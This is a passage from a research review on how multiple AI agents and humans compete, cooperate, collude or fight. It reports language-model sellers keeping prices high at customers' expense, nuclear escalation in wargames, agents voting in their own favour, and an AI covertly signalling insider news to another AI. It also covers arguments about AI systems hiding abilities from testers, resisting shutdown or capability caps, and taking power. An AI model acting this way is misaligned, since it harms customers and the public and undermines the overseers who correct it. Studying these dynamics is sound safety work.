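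The prompt against benevolence tells a resident to act with indifference, "focusing on your own advantage and disregarding their well-being". On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, this lowered GPT-4o's benevolence score from 5.5 to 1.2, while the prompt in favour of benevolence raised it only to 5.9. So the experiment compares an ordinary model with an extremely callous one. It provides little evidence about agents that are slightly less kind than usual, or about whether training would ever produce callous ones.

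The study is still relevant to agents that people deliberately make ruthless, since anyone who deploys an agent can write a similar prompt. The harm from rejecting benevolence also appeared in towns of 100 residents, and the researchers found broadly similar patterns with a model from Mistral, a French developer. But they warn that the threshold for collapse varies with the model, and that a town with more resources or stronger institutions might behave differently.

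### Do agents' values stay different?

If agents influence one another, their values may not stay as different as their designers intended. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how diverse a group of agents is and whether contact makes its members more alike. They had five agents answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, as typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand.

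The researchers measured the distance between each pair of agents' answers and averaged the results. A score of 0 means all the agents gave identical answers. If each question had four possible answers, two agents one step apart on every question would score about 33. The most common answers from real people in the five countries gave a score of 44.07. None of the 18 models that Xu and colleagues tested came close when it played all five parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 36.12, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored only 25.06. Random variation in the models' answers could account for 7 to 15 points, so the real differences between the agents were probably even smaller.

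The comparison with people is limited because it treats each country as one typical person, although people in the same country disagree about many things, and because the human answers date from 2017 to 2020. But the agents were also told to give typical answers, so they should have been able to reproduce the differences between countries.

Accuracy and diversity were almost unrelated. Grok 3's answers were fairly close to those of the real countries on average, but its five agents were much alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents differed more from one another but matched their countries less well. Testing agents one at a time could therefore fail to show how similar they are to one another.

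Using models from several developers helped only a little. Xu and colleagues tried all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five countries, and the most diverse combination scored 1.65 points above the best single model. Choosing different countries didn't close the gap with people either, and the gap grew as the researchers added more agents. But these results come from survey answers, and none of the experiments described here made models from different developers compete for something scarce.

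In another test, each agent saw the other four agents' answers before answering again. Diversity fell in every group, by an average of 1.27 points after one round, and no group returned to its original level within five rounds. The agents' answers also moved slightly closer to those of the real countries, so some of the lost diversity may have been random variation that disappeared once the agents had more information. The fall was small compared with the existing gap between agents and people. Agents that choose whom they talk to might keep their differences for longer, since those in Huang's communities mostly talked to others like themselves.

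Xu and colleagues also looked at whether diversity affects decisions by asking agents to vote for 4 of 13 public projects in areas such as health, education and security. A group with low diversity concentrated its votes on a few projects, while a more diverse group spread its votes more widely. But the two groups represented different sets of countries, so diversity may not have caused the difference.

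If agents do become more alike, they may disagree less about what a community should aim for, but they would also have fewer opportunities for moral trade.

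## Do current AI models compete, cooperate or collude when put together?

Current models compete, cooperate and collude, and the same model can switch from one to another when its situation changes. In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the agents' values. Other experiments leave models as their developers trained them and vary what each agent can gain, whom it serves and which agents it interacts with.

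### Moral choices that cost money

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models behave well in business dilemmas when doing so lowers their payoff. In one, the model runs a company that can train its product on data that respects users' privacy or on data that violates it. If 100 new users are available each month and both the company and its rival respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal cuts the total to 60, and each gets 30. Violating privacy wins a company more users whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which users can also lose their privacy.

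The other game was a public goods game, in which two players put money into a fund that grows and is then split equally between them. If the fund grows by half, each dollar contributed pays each player 75 cents, so the contributor loses 25 cents while the pair together gains 50.

Backmann and colleagues scored each model by how often it cooperated, or by the share of its money it contributed. When the games had no moral content, scores ranged from 0% to 34%. Every model scored higher when privacy, pollution or an honest contract was at stake, but scores still ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. All nine scored lower when a bad month could eliminate them from the game. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current models.

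In most of these tests, the models played against a script that always cooperated or always defected. Four of the models also played one another in the version about pollution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed fairly cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 rarely cooperated with any opponent in the prisoner's dilemma.

Most models were more willing to keep a contract with a business partner than to protect users or the environment. Backmann and colleagues suggest this is because the stories about users and the environment cast the players as competitors. An agent that is honest with its partner may still join that partner in harming someone else.

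Cooperation can also last when strategies compete over many generations. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents through 100 generations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's strategy was a prompt in English, French or Hindi, and strategies spread by copying, with occasional changes. Cooperation survived in all three languages. It was highest in networks where a few agents had many connections and most had few, and it fluctuated widely where all agents were connected to each other. Strategies in Hindi drifted towards defection, and those in French fluctuated most. All the agents ran on one model, so differences in training can't explain these results.

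### Sharing something that can run out

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether agents can avoid exhausting a shared resource. *Theory of Scene (2026)* describes its rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and in each round every agent privately decides how many to take. The remaining fish then double, up to 100. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds.

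Five agents can safely take 10 units each, because the 50 they leave grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50, and the same catch in the next round would empty the lake. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons (2026)*, only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study kept the resource going, and the others failed mostly because they did not work out the long-term effects of their catches.

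Some newer models make a similar mistake when resources are scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model share an energy reserve, each told to keep its own electricity running. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. All three preserved the reserve as long as total demand stayed within its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest within five to seven rounds.

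Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. The models acted as if they valued the future much less than that. They also couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken, which would make restraint harder for anyone.

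Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents in a GovSim fishery discuss the problem, write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. Each agent needed seven fish a round. Eight models played 40 runs in each condition. When fish were plentiful, groups got through all 12 rounds without any agent starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them. The difference was not statistically significant once Rehm allowed for the number of comparisons.

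In the harshest version, the lake could eventually yield only 28 fish a round. Groups avoided starvation in only 2.5% of runs with laws and in none without them. Twenty-eight fish are enough for four agents, so expelling one early could have saved the rest. Across all versions, agents often proposed expulsions, but laws whose previews named a victim passed only 1.6% of the time. Rehm then varied when one such law would take effect. It won approval 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would leave at once, and 55% when the removal would come in a later round. Agents also favored themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85% of the time when the bill would remove another agent and 3% of the time when it would remove Qwen.

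Two changes each raised survival in the harshest version to 27.5%. In one, the agents reasoned at greater length before proposing and voting, and every successful group survived by dropping members. In the other, the group started with 100 units of savings, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised survival to 15%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The savings worked because the group no longer had to choose which members to drop, a need that no voting rule could remove.

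### Escalation in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) stressed that this behaviour was hard to predict.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* reports much higher rates of nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76% at least one threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland. The options included eight kinds of concession, from a token gesture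 to complete surrender, but no model chose any. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, a built-in rule for accidents replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne's totals for the models' behaviour include them. The totals may overstate how often models chose to escalate.

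A rate per game also sounds more alarming than a rate per decision. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include at least one strike.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured single decisions instead. It asked eight models to advise a state in 76 crises, with options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. No opponent responded to the models' decisions, so the tests can't show how a crisis would develop.

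In Payne's games, the outcome depended heavily on which models were paired. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and shows of force. Because each model played against a copy of itself, differences in training between opponents caused neither outcome, although the two leaders had different profiles and forces.

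In *LLMs as Strategic Actors (2026)*, human participants escalated too, and both they and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. But *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

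### Are the models only playing a role?

A model may escalate because it is imitating the kind of leader found in books about nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that published work on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. A model trained on such texts would learn to sound hawkish even if the officials who wrote them were privately cautious.

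Payne's prompts add to this problem. They described one leader as unpredictable, and Gemini then called its own unpredictability a strategic tool. In one scenario, the player read that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated this as a reason to attack.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. But all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game, possibly because nobody would actually die.

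Models in wargames play a role set by a prompt, which is a good reason not to treat wargames as evidence of models' preferences. But models might still act the same way when deployed, because a deployed agent also gets its role from a prompt, and whoever writes that prompt could describe a real decision as a game.

### Sellers that keep prices high

In a market, cooperation between agents can harm customers. Suppose two shops pay $8 for an item, competition keeps its price at $10, and 100 people buy it. If both shops raise the price by 22%, to $12.20, and ten people stop buying, the shops' combined profit rises from $200 to $378. The remaining 90 customers pay $198 more in total, and the other ten go without. A price war would reduce the shops' profits but leave their customers better off.

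Shops can keep prices high without discussing them if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two shops that keep prices high get 3 each per round. A shop that undercuts the other gets 4 once, then 1 in every later round if the other responds by keeping its price low permanently. Keeping the price high is the better choice if the shop values each round's profit more than a third as much as the previous round's.

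According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a study by Fish and colleagues claims to be the first experimental test of whether language-model sellers collude on their own. The sellers in that study set prices above the competitive level without being told to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) then tested whether such collusion survives when sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and told some sellers to maximise long-term profit and others to consider only the short term.

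| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | About 0% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences between the sellers' goals protected customers, because a short-sighted seller gains more from undercutting and is less likely to punish a rival that does the same. Differences in ability did not protect them, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Adding competitors helped only once there were four or more. Prices also stayed close to the competitive level when a language model faced a simpler learning program, apparently because that program couldn't interpret its rival's signals.

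How a company connects a model to its market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods, with every customer buying from the cheaper one. Economic theory predicts that one round of such competition will push prices almost to cost. In one arrangement, the model chose a price every round after reading the raw record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices. Prices stayed high when both sellers used this arrangement. In another, the model read a summary once every 25 rounds and set probabilities from which a program drew the prices. When both sellers used this one, prices moved towards cost.

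When sellers used different arrangements, one sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less. The first then cut its price from time to time to win back sales, and both prices stayed above cost. Customers can therefore overpay even when sellers visibly undercut each other. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but warn competition authorities that checking the model and its prompt will not be enough.

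Companies have reason to adopt these language-model sellers, since the models earned more than ordinary pricing programs that learn only from their own profits. In markets with only those programs, prices took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near cost, and language models could profit while their rivals were still learning.

### Agents outside the laboratory

Some agents already set real prices. Keppo and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop, and Delta Air Lines' announcement that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares. They think these uses are too recent for there to be enough public data to show whether the agents collude.

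Agents also meet on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in 2026. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) see agent platforms as a sign that open-ended communities of agents are becoming possible, but argue that a true society of agents doesn't exist yet. It would need shared rules, independent decision-making, lasting interaction on a large scale and members with their own goals, and they think existing systems have only some of these.

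Lee and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of similar agents developed shared conventions without anyone directing them. The groups also developed strong collective biases, even when the individual agents were unbiased. Because the agents were so alike, the experiment is evidence about coordination, not about conflict between agents with different values.

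### How far the results depend on model, prompt and incentive

In most of these experiments, copies of a single model produced both the good and the bad outcomes. They overdrew a reserve, fought a nuclear war and kept prices high even though they had all been trained the same way. Their incentives and what they could see of one another often mattered more than differences in training. Backmann and colleagues tested which features of a situation best predicted a model's moral choices. For each of the four models they analysed most closely, the best or second-best predictor was which of the two games the model was playing.

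Prompts mattered when they changed the meaning of the situation. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved the morality scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, whereas adding a moral story raised GPT-4o's score from 20.1% to 68.1%. In Rehm's tests, a single sentence of framing could raise how often agents voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances (2026)*, which simulated a dispute over Greenland, found a smaller effect. Models escalated in 16.1% of rounds when the prompt stressed norms, compared with 22.2% in another version. Answers also varied when the question stayed the same. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts.

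Changing the incentives could make a model that seemed restrained act aggressively. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. A player that is certain to lose when time runs out has little reason not to escalate. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

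## Would AI systems and humans come into conflict?

AI systems could come into conflict with humans for the same reasons they could with each other, but some of those reasons would probably be stronger. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024) applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems that have goals at odds with people's, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and far stronger ones would not need to bargain. Goldstein concludes that there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally, though he doesn't put a number on it.

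AI systems could fight humans without forming a government, because a looser group could still fight a civil war, and most wars today are civil wars. Goldstein describes how they could form a government, starting by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pooling funds, setting up police forces and collecting taxes.

### Why a war might start

Two sides can be too confident for any peaceful deal to satisfy both, even if neither is certain of victory. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what they are dividing. If each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects a war to give it 52% of the original total on average, and no division can give both that much. In this example, no deal can satisfy both sides if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

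Goldstein thinks the odds of winning a war between humans and AI systems would be unusually hard to estimate. People measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, but a score of 90% on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely a system is to win a war. There has also been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons might be useless against software, and researchers have little insight into how an AI system will pursue its goals.

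But two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore gives further reasons they might disagree: they may analyse evidence differently, each has a reason to bluff, and people may assume that AI systems will always be docile. People could plausibly make that assumption, but it would be a mistake, so it doesn't support the claim that war could break out between two rational parties.

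His argument about growing power is stronger. AI systems tend to improve predictably with more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly. Progress could speed up if AI systems help build their successors. Humans might then attack while they still had the advantage, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and AI systems that foresaw this might strike first. Some of the obvious compromises would also shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system in every later dispute and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

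### Keeping a war limited

If a war started, each side could fight a limited war, avoiding some targets and weapons, or a total war. Goldstein gives these payoffs, with the AI side's first.

| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI side fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **AI side fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that focal points help human enemies hold back. These are conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline, a border or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

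Focal points often work because the same limit matters to both sides. An army may spare enemy cities so that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. This is a good reason to expect a war to be very destructive, but not to expect one to start, because in the bargaining model a more destructive war makes more deals preferable to fighting.

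### Testing the proposed remedies

Goldstein recommends better tests of AI abilities, more research into how AI systems reason, and war games. These could bring the two sides' estimates closer together, although an AI system that expected a fight would have reason to hide some of its abilities from testers. Accurate tests also wouldn't stop power from shifting, and they might make humans more likely to attack by showing them how quickly their advantage was shrinking.

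A cap on AI capabilities, which he also proposes, would deal with the shift directly. But each company or state would gain by exceeding the cap while its rivals kept to it. AI systems with their own goals would probably resist a cap too, so the best time to agree on one is before they are strong enough to bargain over it.

Goldstein suggests creating focal points by giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that each side has a border to respect. He also takes up the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list", which might match each human city to a computing cluster that humans would destroy if AI systems destroyed the city. But a territory could also give AI systems a secure base where they grow stronger, and the price list would deter only an AI system that couldn't move its work elsewhere.

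He also proposes making AI systems citizens of democratic states, or helping them form their own, because democracies almost never fight one another. The evidence for that pattern comes from states with human voters, who can't copy themselves. If each copy of an AI system had a vote, one system could make enough copies to outvote a country's human citizens.

He also suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that they find it harder to act together. He borrows Schelling's example of twenty people who fail to overpower a man with six bullets because they can't coordinate. But AI systems that can't organise an attack may also be unable to keep a treaty, so humans who made peace with some of them would have no assurance about the rest.

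### Rights that would make trade pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for a different remedy, which is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies do. Their argument depends only on how AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals only partly match the owner's, the owner has a reason to replace it with one that matches better, and the system has a reason to resist. The state would take the owner's side, so the system also has a reason to disable the state. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI systems as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. The table shows how trade changes their illustrative payoffs.

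| | Without rights | With rights, if peace allows 2,000 trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither attacks** | 3,000 each | 6,000 each |
| **Only one attacks** | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| **Both attack** | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |

If AI systems have no rights, they and humans face a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish AI systems doesn't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. The two sides also can't rely on a contract not to fight, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

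A right not to be deleted would work only in some cases. Humans could still make AI systems work for them, but would have to treat them less harshly. AI systems would accept this arrangement only if they got more than 1,000 from it, and humans would prefer it to leaving AI systems alone only if they got more than 3,000. The total must therefore exceed 4,000, which it can if an unopposed attack yields 5,000. If an unopposed attack yielded only 3,999, the total would be too small, although the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

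Trade increases the total that humans and AI systems have between them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals, and a court can enforce a deal of that size. In the model, each trade gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 units it could get from a successful attack.

Peace is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack. With the payoffs in the table, a side should choose trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If each side expected a payoff of 10,000 from trade, the threshold would be about 17%. Salib and Goldstein want to grant AI systems rights while they are still weak, because giving up the chance to exploit them would be a credible sign of good faith.

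In the model, a distant trade is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, less than an attack. With a thousand trades a year and a discount of 5% a year, the series would be worth nearly 60,000. The argument therefore holds only if trade is frequent and both sides expect it to last.

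They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is weaker for trade between humans and machines, because the people studied had similar needs and abilities, while machines might one day do every job better than humans.

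### Would trade leave humans enough to live on?

Salib and Goldstein think trade could continue even then, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays Betty, a slower accountant, $300 to do them, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system might pay people to maintain its servers if it had more valuable uses for its computing time.

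But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If hiring a person for a day saves an AI system computing time worth $20, the system will pay at most $20, even if the person's food and shelter cost $30. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always a wage at which Britain's working horses could have kept their jobs, but it wouldn't have paid for their feed. Their number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million in 1924.

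*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum post, objects that horses never chose to trade and couldn't refuse. But it also notes that Europeans could have profited from trading with Native Americans, yet could gain more by taking their land. Similarly, an AI system that seized farms and power stations could go on using them, whereas the model sets the spoils of war at a fixed 5,000.

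Human labour might be hard to sell at any price if AI systems did better work. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* gives the example of a patient who wouldn't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon were better.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would fail if AI systems ran short of something people need to survive, such as energy. They are more hopeful if the shortage is of specialised chips, which people can live without. They also suggest a system that would cripple chip production if AI systems attacked, so that going to war would harm them. If labour lost its value, humans' share would depend on threats like this.

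### Would rights speed up the shift in power?

An AI system that owned property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. In a forum discussion of the article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this would depend on whether humans kept an advantage in producing some goods. To slow this shift in ownership, Salib and Goldstein would withhold the rights to self-improvement, unlimited copying and full privacy. They would also require AI systems to disclose information to regulators.

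They argue that giving AI systems rights can't make war more likely, because war is practically certain without them, although rights could delay a war until AI systems were strong enough to win it easily. The near certainty of war follows from their choice to model the starting point as a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that other games might describe it, and if peace were already possible without rights, granting them could create a new danger.

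Suppose again that war destroys 20 of the 100 units the two sides are dividing, and that each side has an even chance of winning. Humans can expect 40 from fighting now. If AI systems will soon have an 80% chance of winning, they could then expect 64 from fighting, which leaves humans at most 36 in any later deal. Humans would do better to attack now.

Now suppose trade raises the total to 125 for as long as peace lasts. Humans could then keep up to 61 in a later deal and would have no reason to attack now. But if the AI systems set the terms, they could offer humans as little as 16, which is what humans could expect from fighting by then. Trade prevents war in this example only if humans keep enough bargaining power to claim some of the gains.

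### Do disagreements among AI systems protect humans?

These models treat AI systems as a single player, but systems with different values might restrain one another. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have varied AI systems check one another's work, because systems with different aims and information would find it hard to collude. Robin Hanson suggested in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that AI systems that relied on the same laws as humans would have a reason not to rob humans, since doing so could undermine the laws the systems needed for dealing with each other.

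Humans might also ally with some AI systems against others. Suppose two AI systems each have 40% of all military power, humans have 20%, and the stronger alliance always wins. Each AI system needs the humans to beat the other, so humans can demand large concessions in return for their support.

But the two AI systems could ally and divide what the humans have. They might find this easier than allying with humans if they can read each other's code. They could do this even with different values, since the farm agent and the fish agent could both gain by taking water from a nearby town. Language models acting as sellers have already kept prices high at their customers' expense. Shared laws may not protect humans either. European settlers upheld property rights among themselves while taking land from Native Americans.

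Humans also need enough power to affect the result. If they had only 2% of the power, they could tip the balance between two AI systems with 49% each, but not between one with 55% and one with 43%. The hopeful argument therefore depends on humans keeping substantial resources, the AI systems being fairly evenly matched, and humans being able to make promises at least as believable as those the AI systems make to each other. The pessimistic argument depends on the AI systems agreeing on how to divide what they take. They might fail to agree for the same reasons as other bargainers, such as fear that the partner with the larger share will attack next.

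If AI systems fought each other, humans could suffer as bystanders, especially if data centres were in cities. Alignment wouldn't remove this danger, because AI systems that faithfully serve rival groups could still fight.

### Losing influence without a fight

Humans could also lose control of their future without any AI system attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that step-by-step progress in AI could erode people's influence over the systems that run society, including the economy, culture and the state, even without hostile AI or a single dramatic advance.

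Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages can't easily ignore a general strike, but it could if AI companies paid nearly all its taxes. Competition could also reduce people's influence. A company that kept people in charge might lose customers to one that let AI make decisions faster and more cheaply. Companies would then have a reason to hand over control, even if all their owners would have preferred to keep it.

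The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar outcome in a 2021 essay on "multipolar failure". In one of his stories, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they use up resources that people need to survive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more familiar route, in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford basic necessities. It classifies the risk as unintentional and arising from many agents, so switching off one dangerous system wouldn't remove it.

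One reply is that people could have an income and political influence without wages. They could own shares in AI companies, or vote for governments that taxed those companies and paid everyone a pension. This could work for a long time, but only if companies and officials kept respecting those claims when they no longer needed people's labour. AI advisers could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise, provided the advisers served their users well.

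*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios and points out that they all assume progress in AI will continue without interruption. A long pause would give people time to change their laws and institutions. But the scenarios don't depend on sudden progress, so evidence against a rapid takeoff does little to weaken them.

Gradual loss of human influence also weakens one safeguard in the case for AI rights. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to withdraw those rights after a frightening event, such as a failed attempt to seize power. If humans lost influence through lawful trade, there might be no such event, and by the time most people objected, society might depend too heavily on AI systems to reverse course.

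## Can many agents keep order without a single ruler?

Many agents can keep order without a ruler if each expects to lose more by cheating than it gains, because the others will punish it or refuse to deal with it. The simplest model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

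### Cooperation through repetition

Like the shops that kept their prices high, two agents can keep cooperating if they play this game repeatedly and each threatens to stop for good if the other ever defects. A defector gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later round. Let d be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. If d is 0.5, cooperating forever is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or 6 in total, while defecting is worth 5. If d is 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 4.33, so the threat doesn't deter defection. Cooperating and defecting are worth the same when d is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third.

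The value of d depends on the chance of meeting again as well as on patience. An agent that values a point in the next round at 90% of a point now, but has only a 30% chance of playing another round, has a d of 0.27 and would defect. Cooperation also requires that the agents not know which round will be the last. If they know that there will be ten, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the tenth. Cooperating in the ninth then earns them nothing later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

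If punishment is permanent, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. When two agents each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, cooperation has only about a 13% chance of lasting 100 rounds. The agents could instead both defect for one round after any cheating and then cooperate again. A cheater would gain 1 and then lose 2 in the next round, so this milder threat deters cheating if d is at least a half.

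The same kind of threat can hold a bad arrangement in place. Suppose A cooperates in every round, B cooperates only in every second round, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. A averages 1.5 points a round and B averages 3.5. If d is 0.8, A does better by accepting this than by defecting, because defecting would soon leave it with 1 point a round. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, provided each gets more than it could guarantee itself. Permanent mutual defection is also always an equilibrium.

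### What repetition requires of AI agents

Threats of this kind work only if an agent that cheats cannot shed its record, others can see what it did, and it cannot destroy whoever would punish it.

An AI agent can leave its record behind by opening a new account. If everyone cooperates with newcomers, an agent that cheats and then renames itself after each round gets a payoff of 4 every time, so cooperating is never more profitable, however patient the agent is. One operator can also run thousands of copies that vouch for each other. An agent whose memory is reset by its operator may forget whom to punish, and one that is about to be deleted may ignore future consequences. A developer can also put a different model behind a trusted name.

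However, an agent's owner usually outlasts it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving each agent an unforgeable identity and tying the agent, and any agents it helps create, to the owner's legal identity. They would also make agents deposit a bond before taking on risky work. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains 1 point, so the threat of losing a bond worth more than 1 point deters cheating if every cheat is caught. If half of all cheats escape, the bond must be worth more than 2 points.

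Hidden cheating weakens threats even if it is discovered later. If a victim notices cheating one round late, the cheater gets 4 twice before the punishment starts, and the value of d needed for cooperation rises from 0.33 to about 0.58. Copying makes cheating harder to detect, because one copy of an agent can behave well in public while another cheats elsewhere. Agents can also hide what they tell each other. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* describes a study in which an AI system had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it talked about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI system decoded the warning.

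An attack that eliminates the victim also removes the agent that would have punished the attacker. Suppose an attack has some chance of eliminating the victim, after which the attacker gets 4 in every round, and otherwise leads to permanent mutual defection. With a 50% chance of success, d must be at least two thirds for cooperation to last. With a two-thirds chance, the attacker can expect an average of 3 in every later round, the same as from cooperation, and it has already gained a point by attacking, so even a very patient agent does better by attacking. Such attacks are easier between software agents if one can delete another, though backups stored elsewhere would make them harder.

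### Reputation

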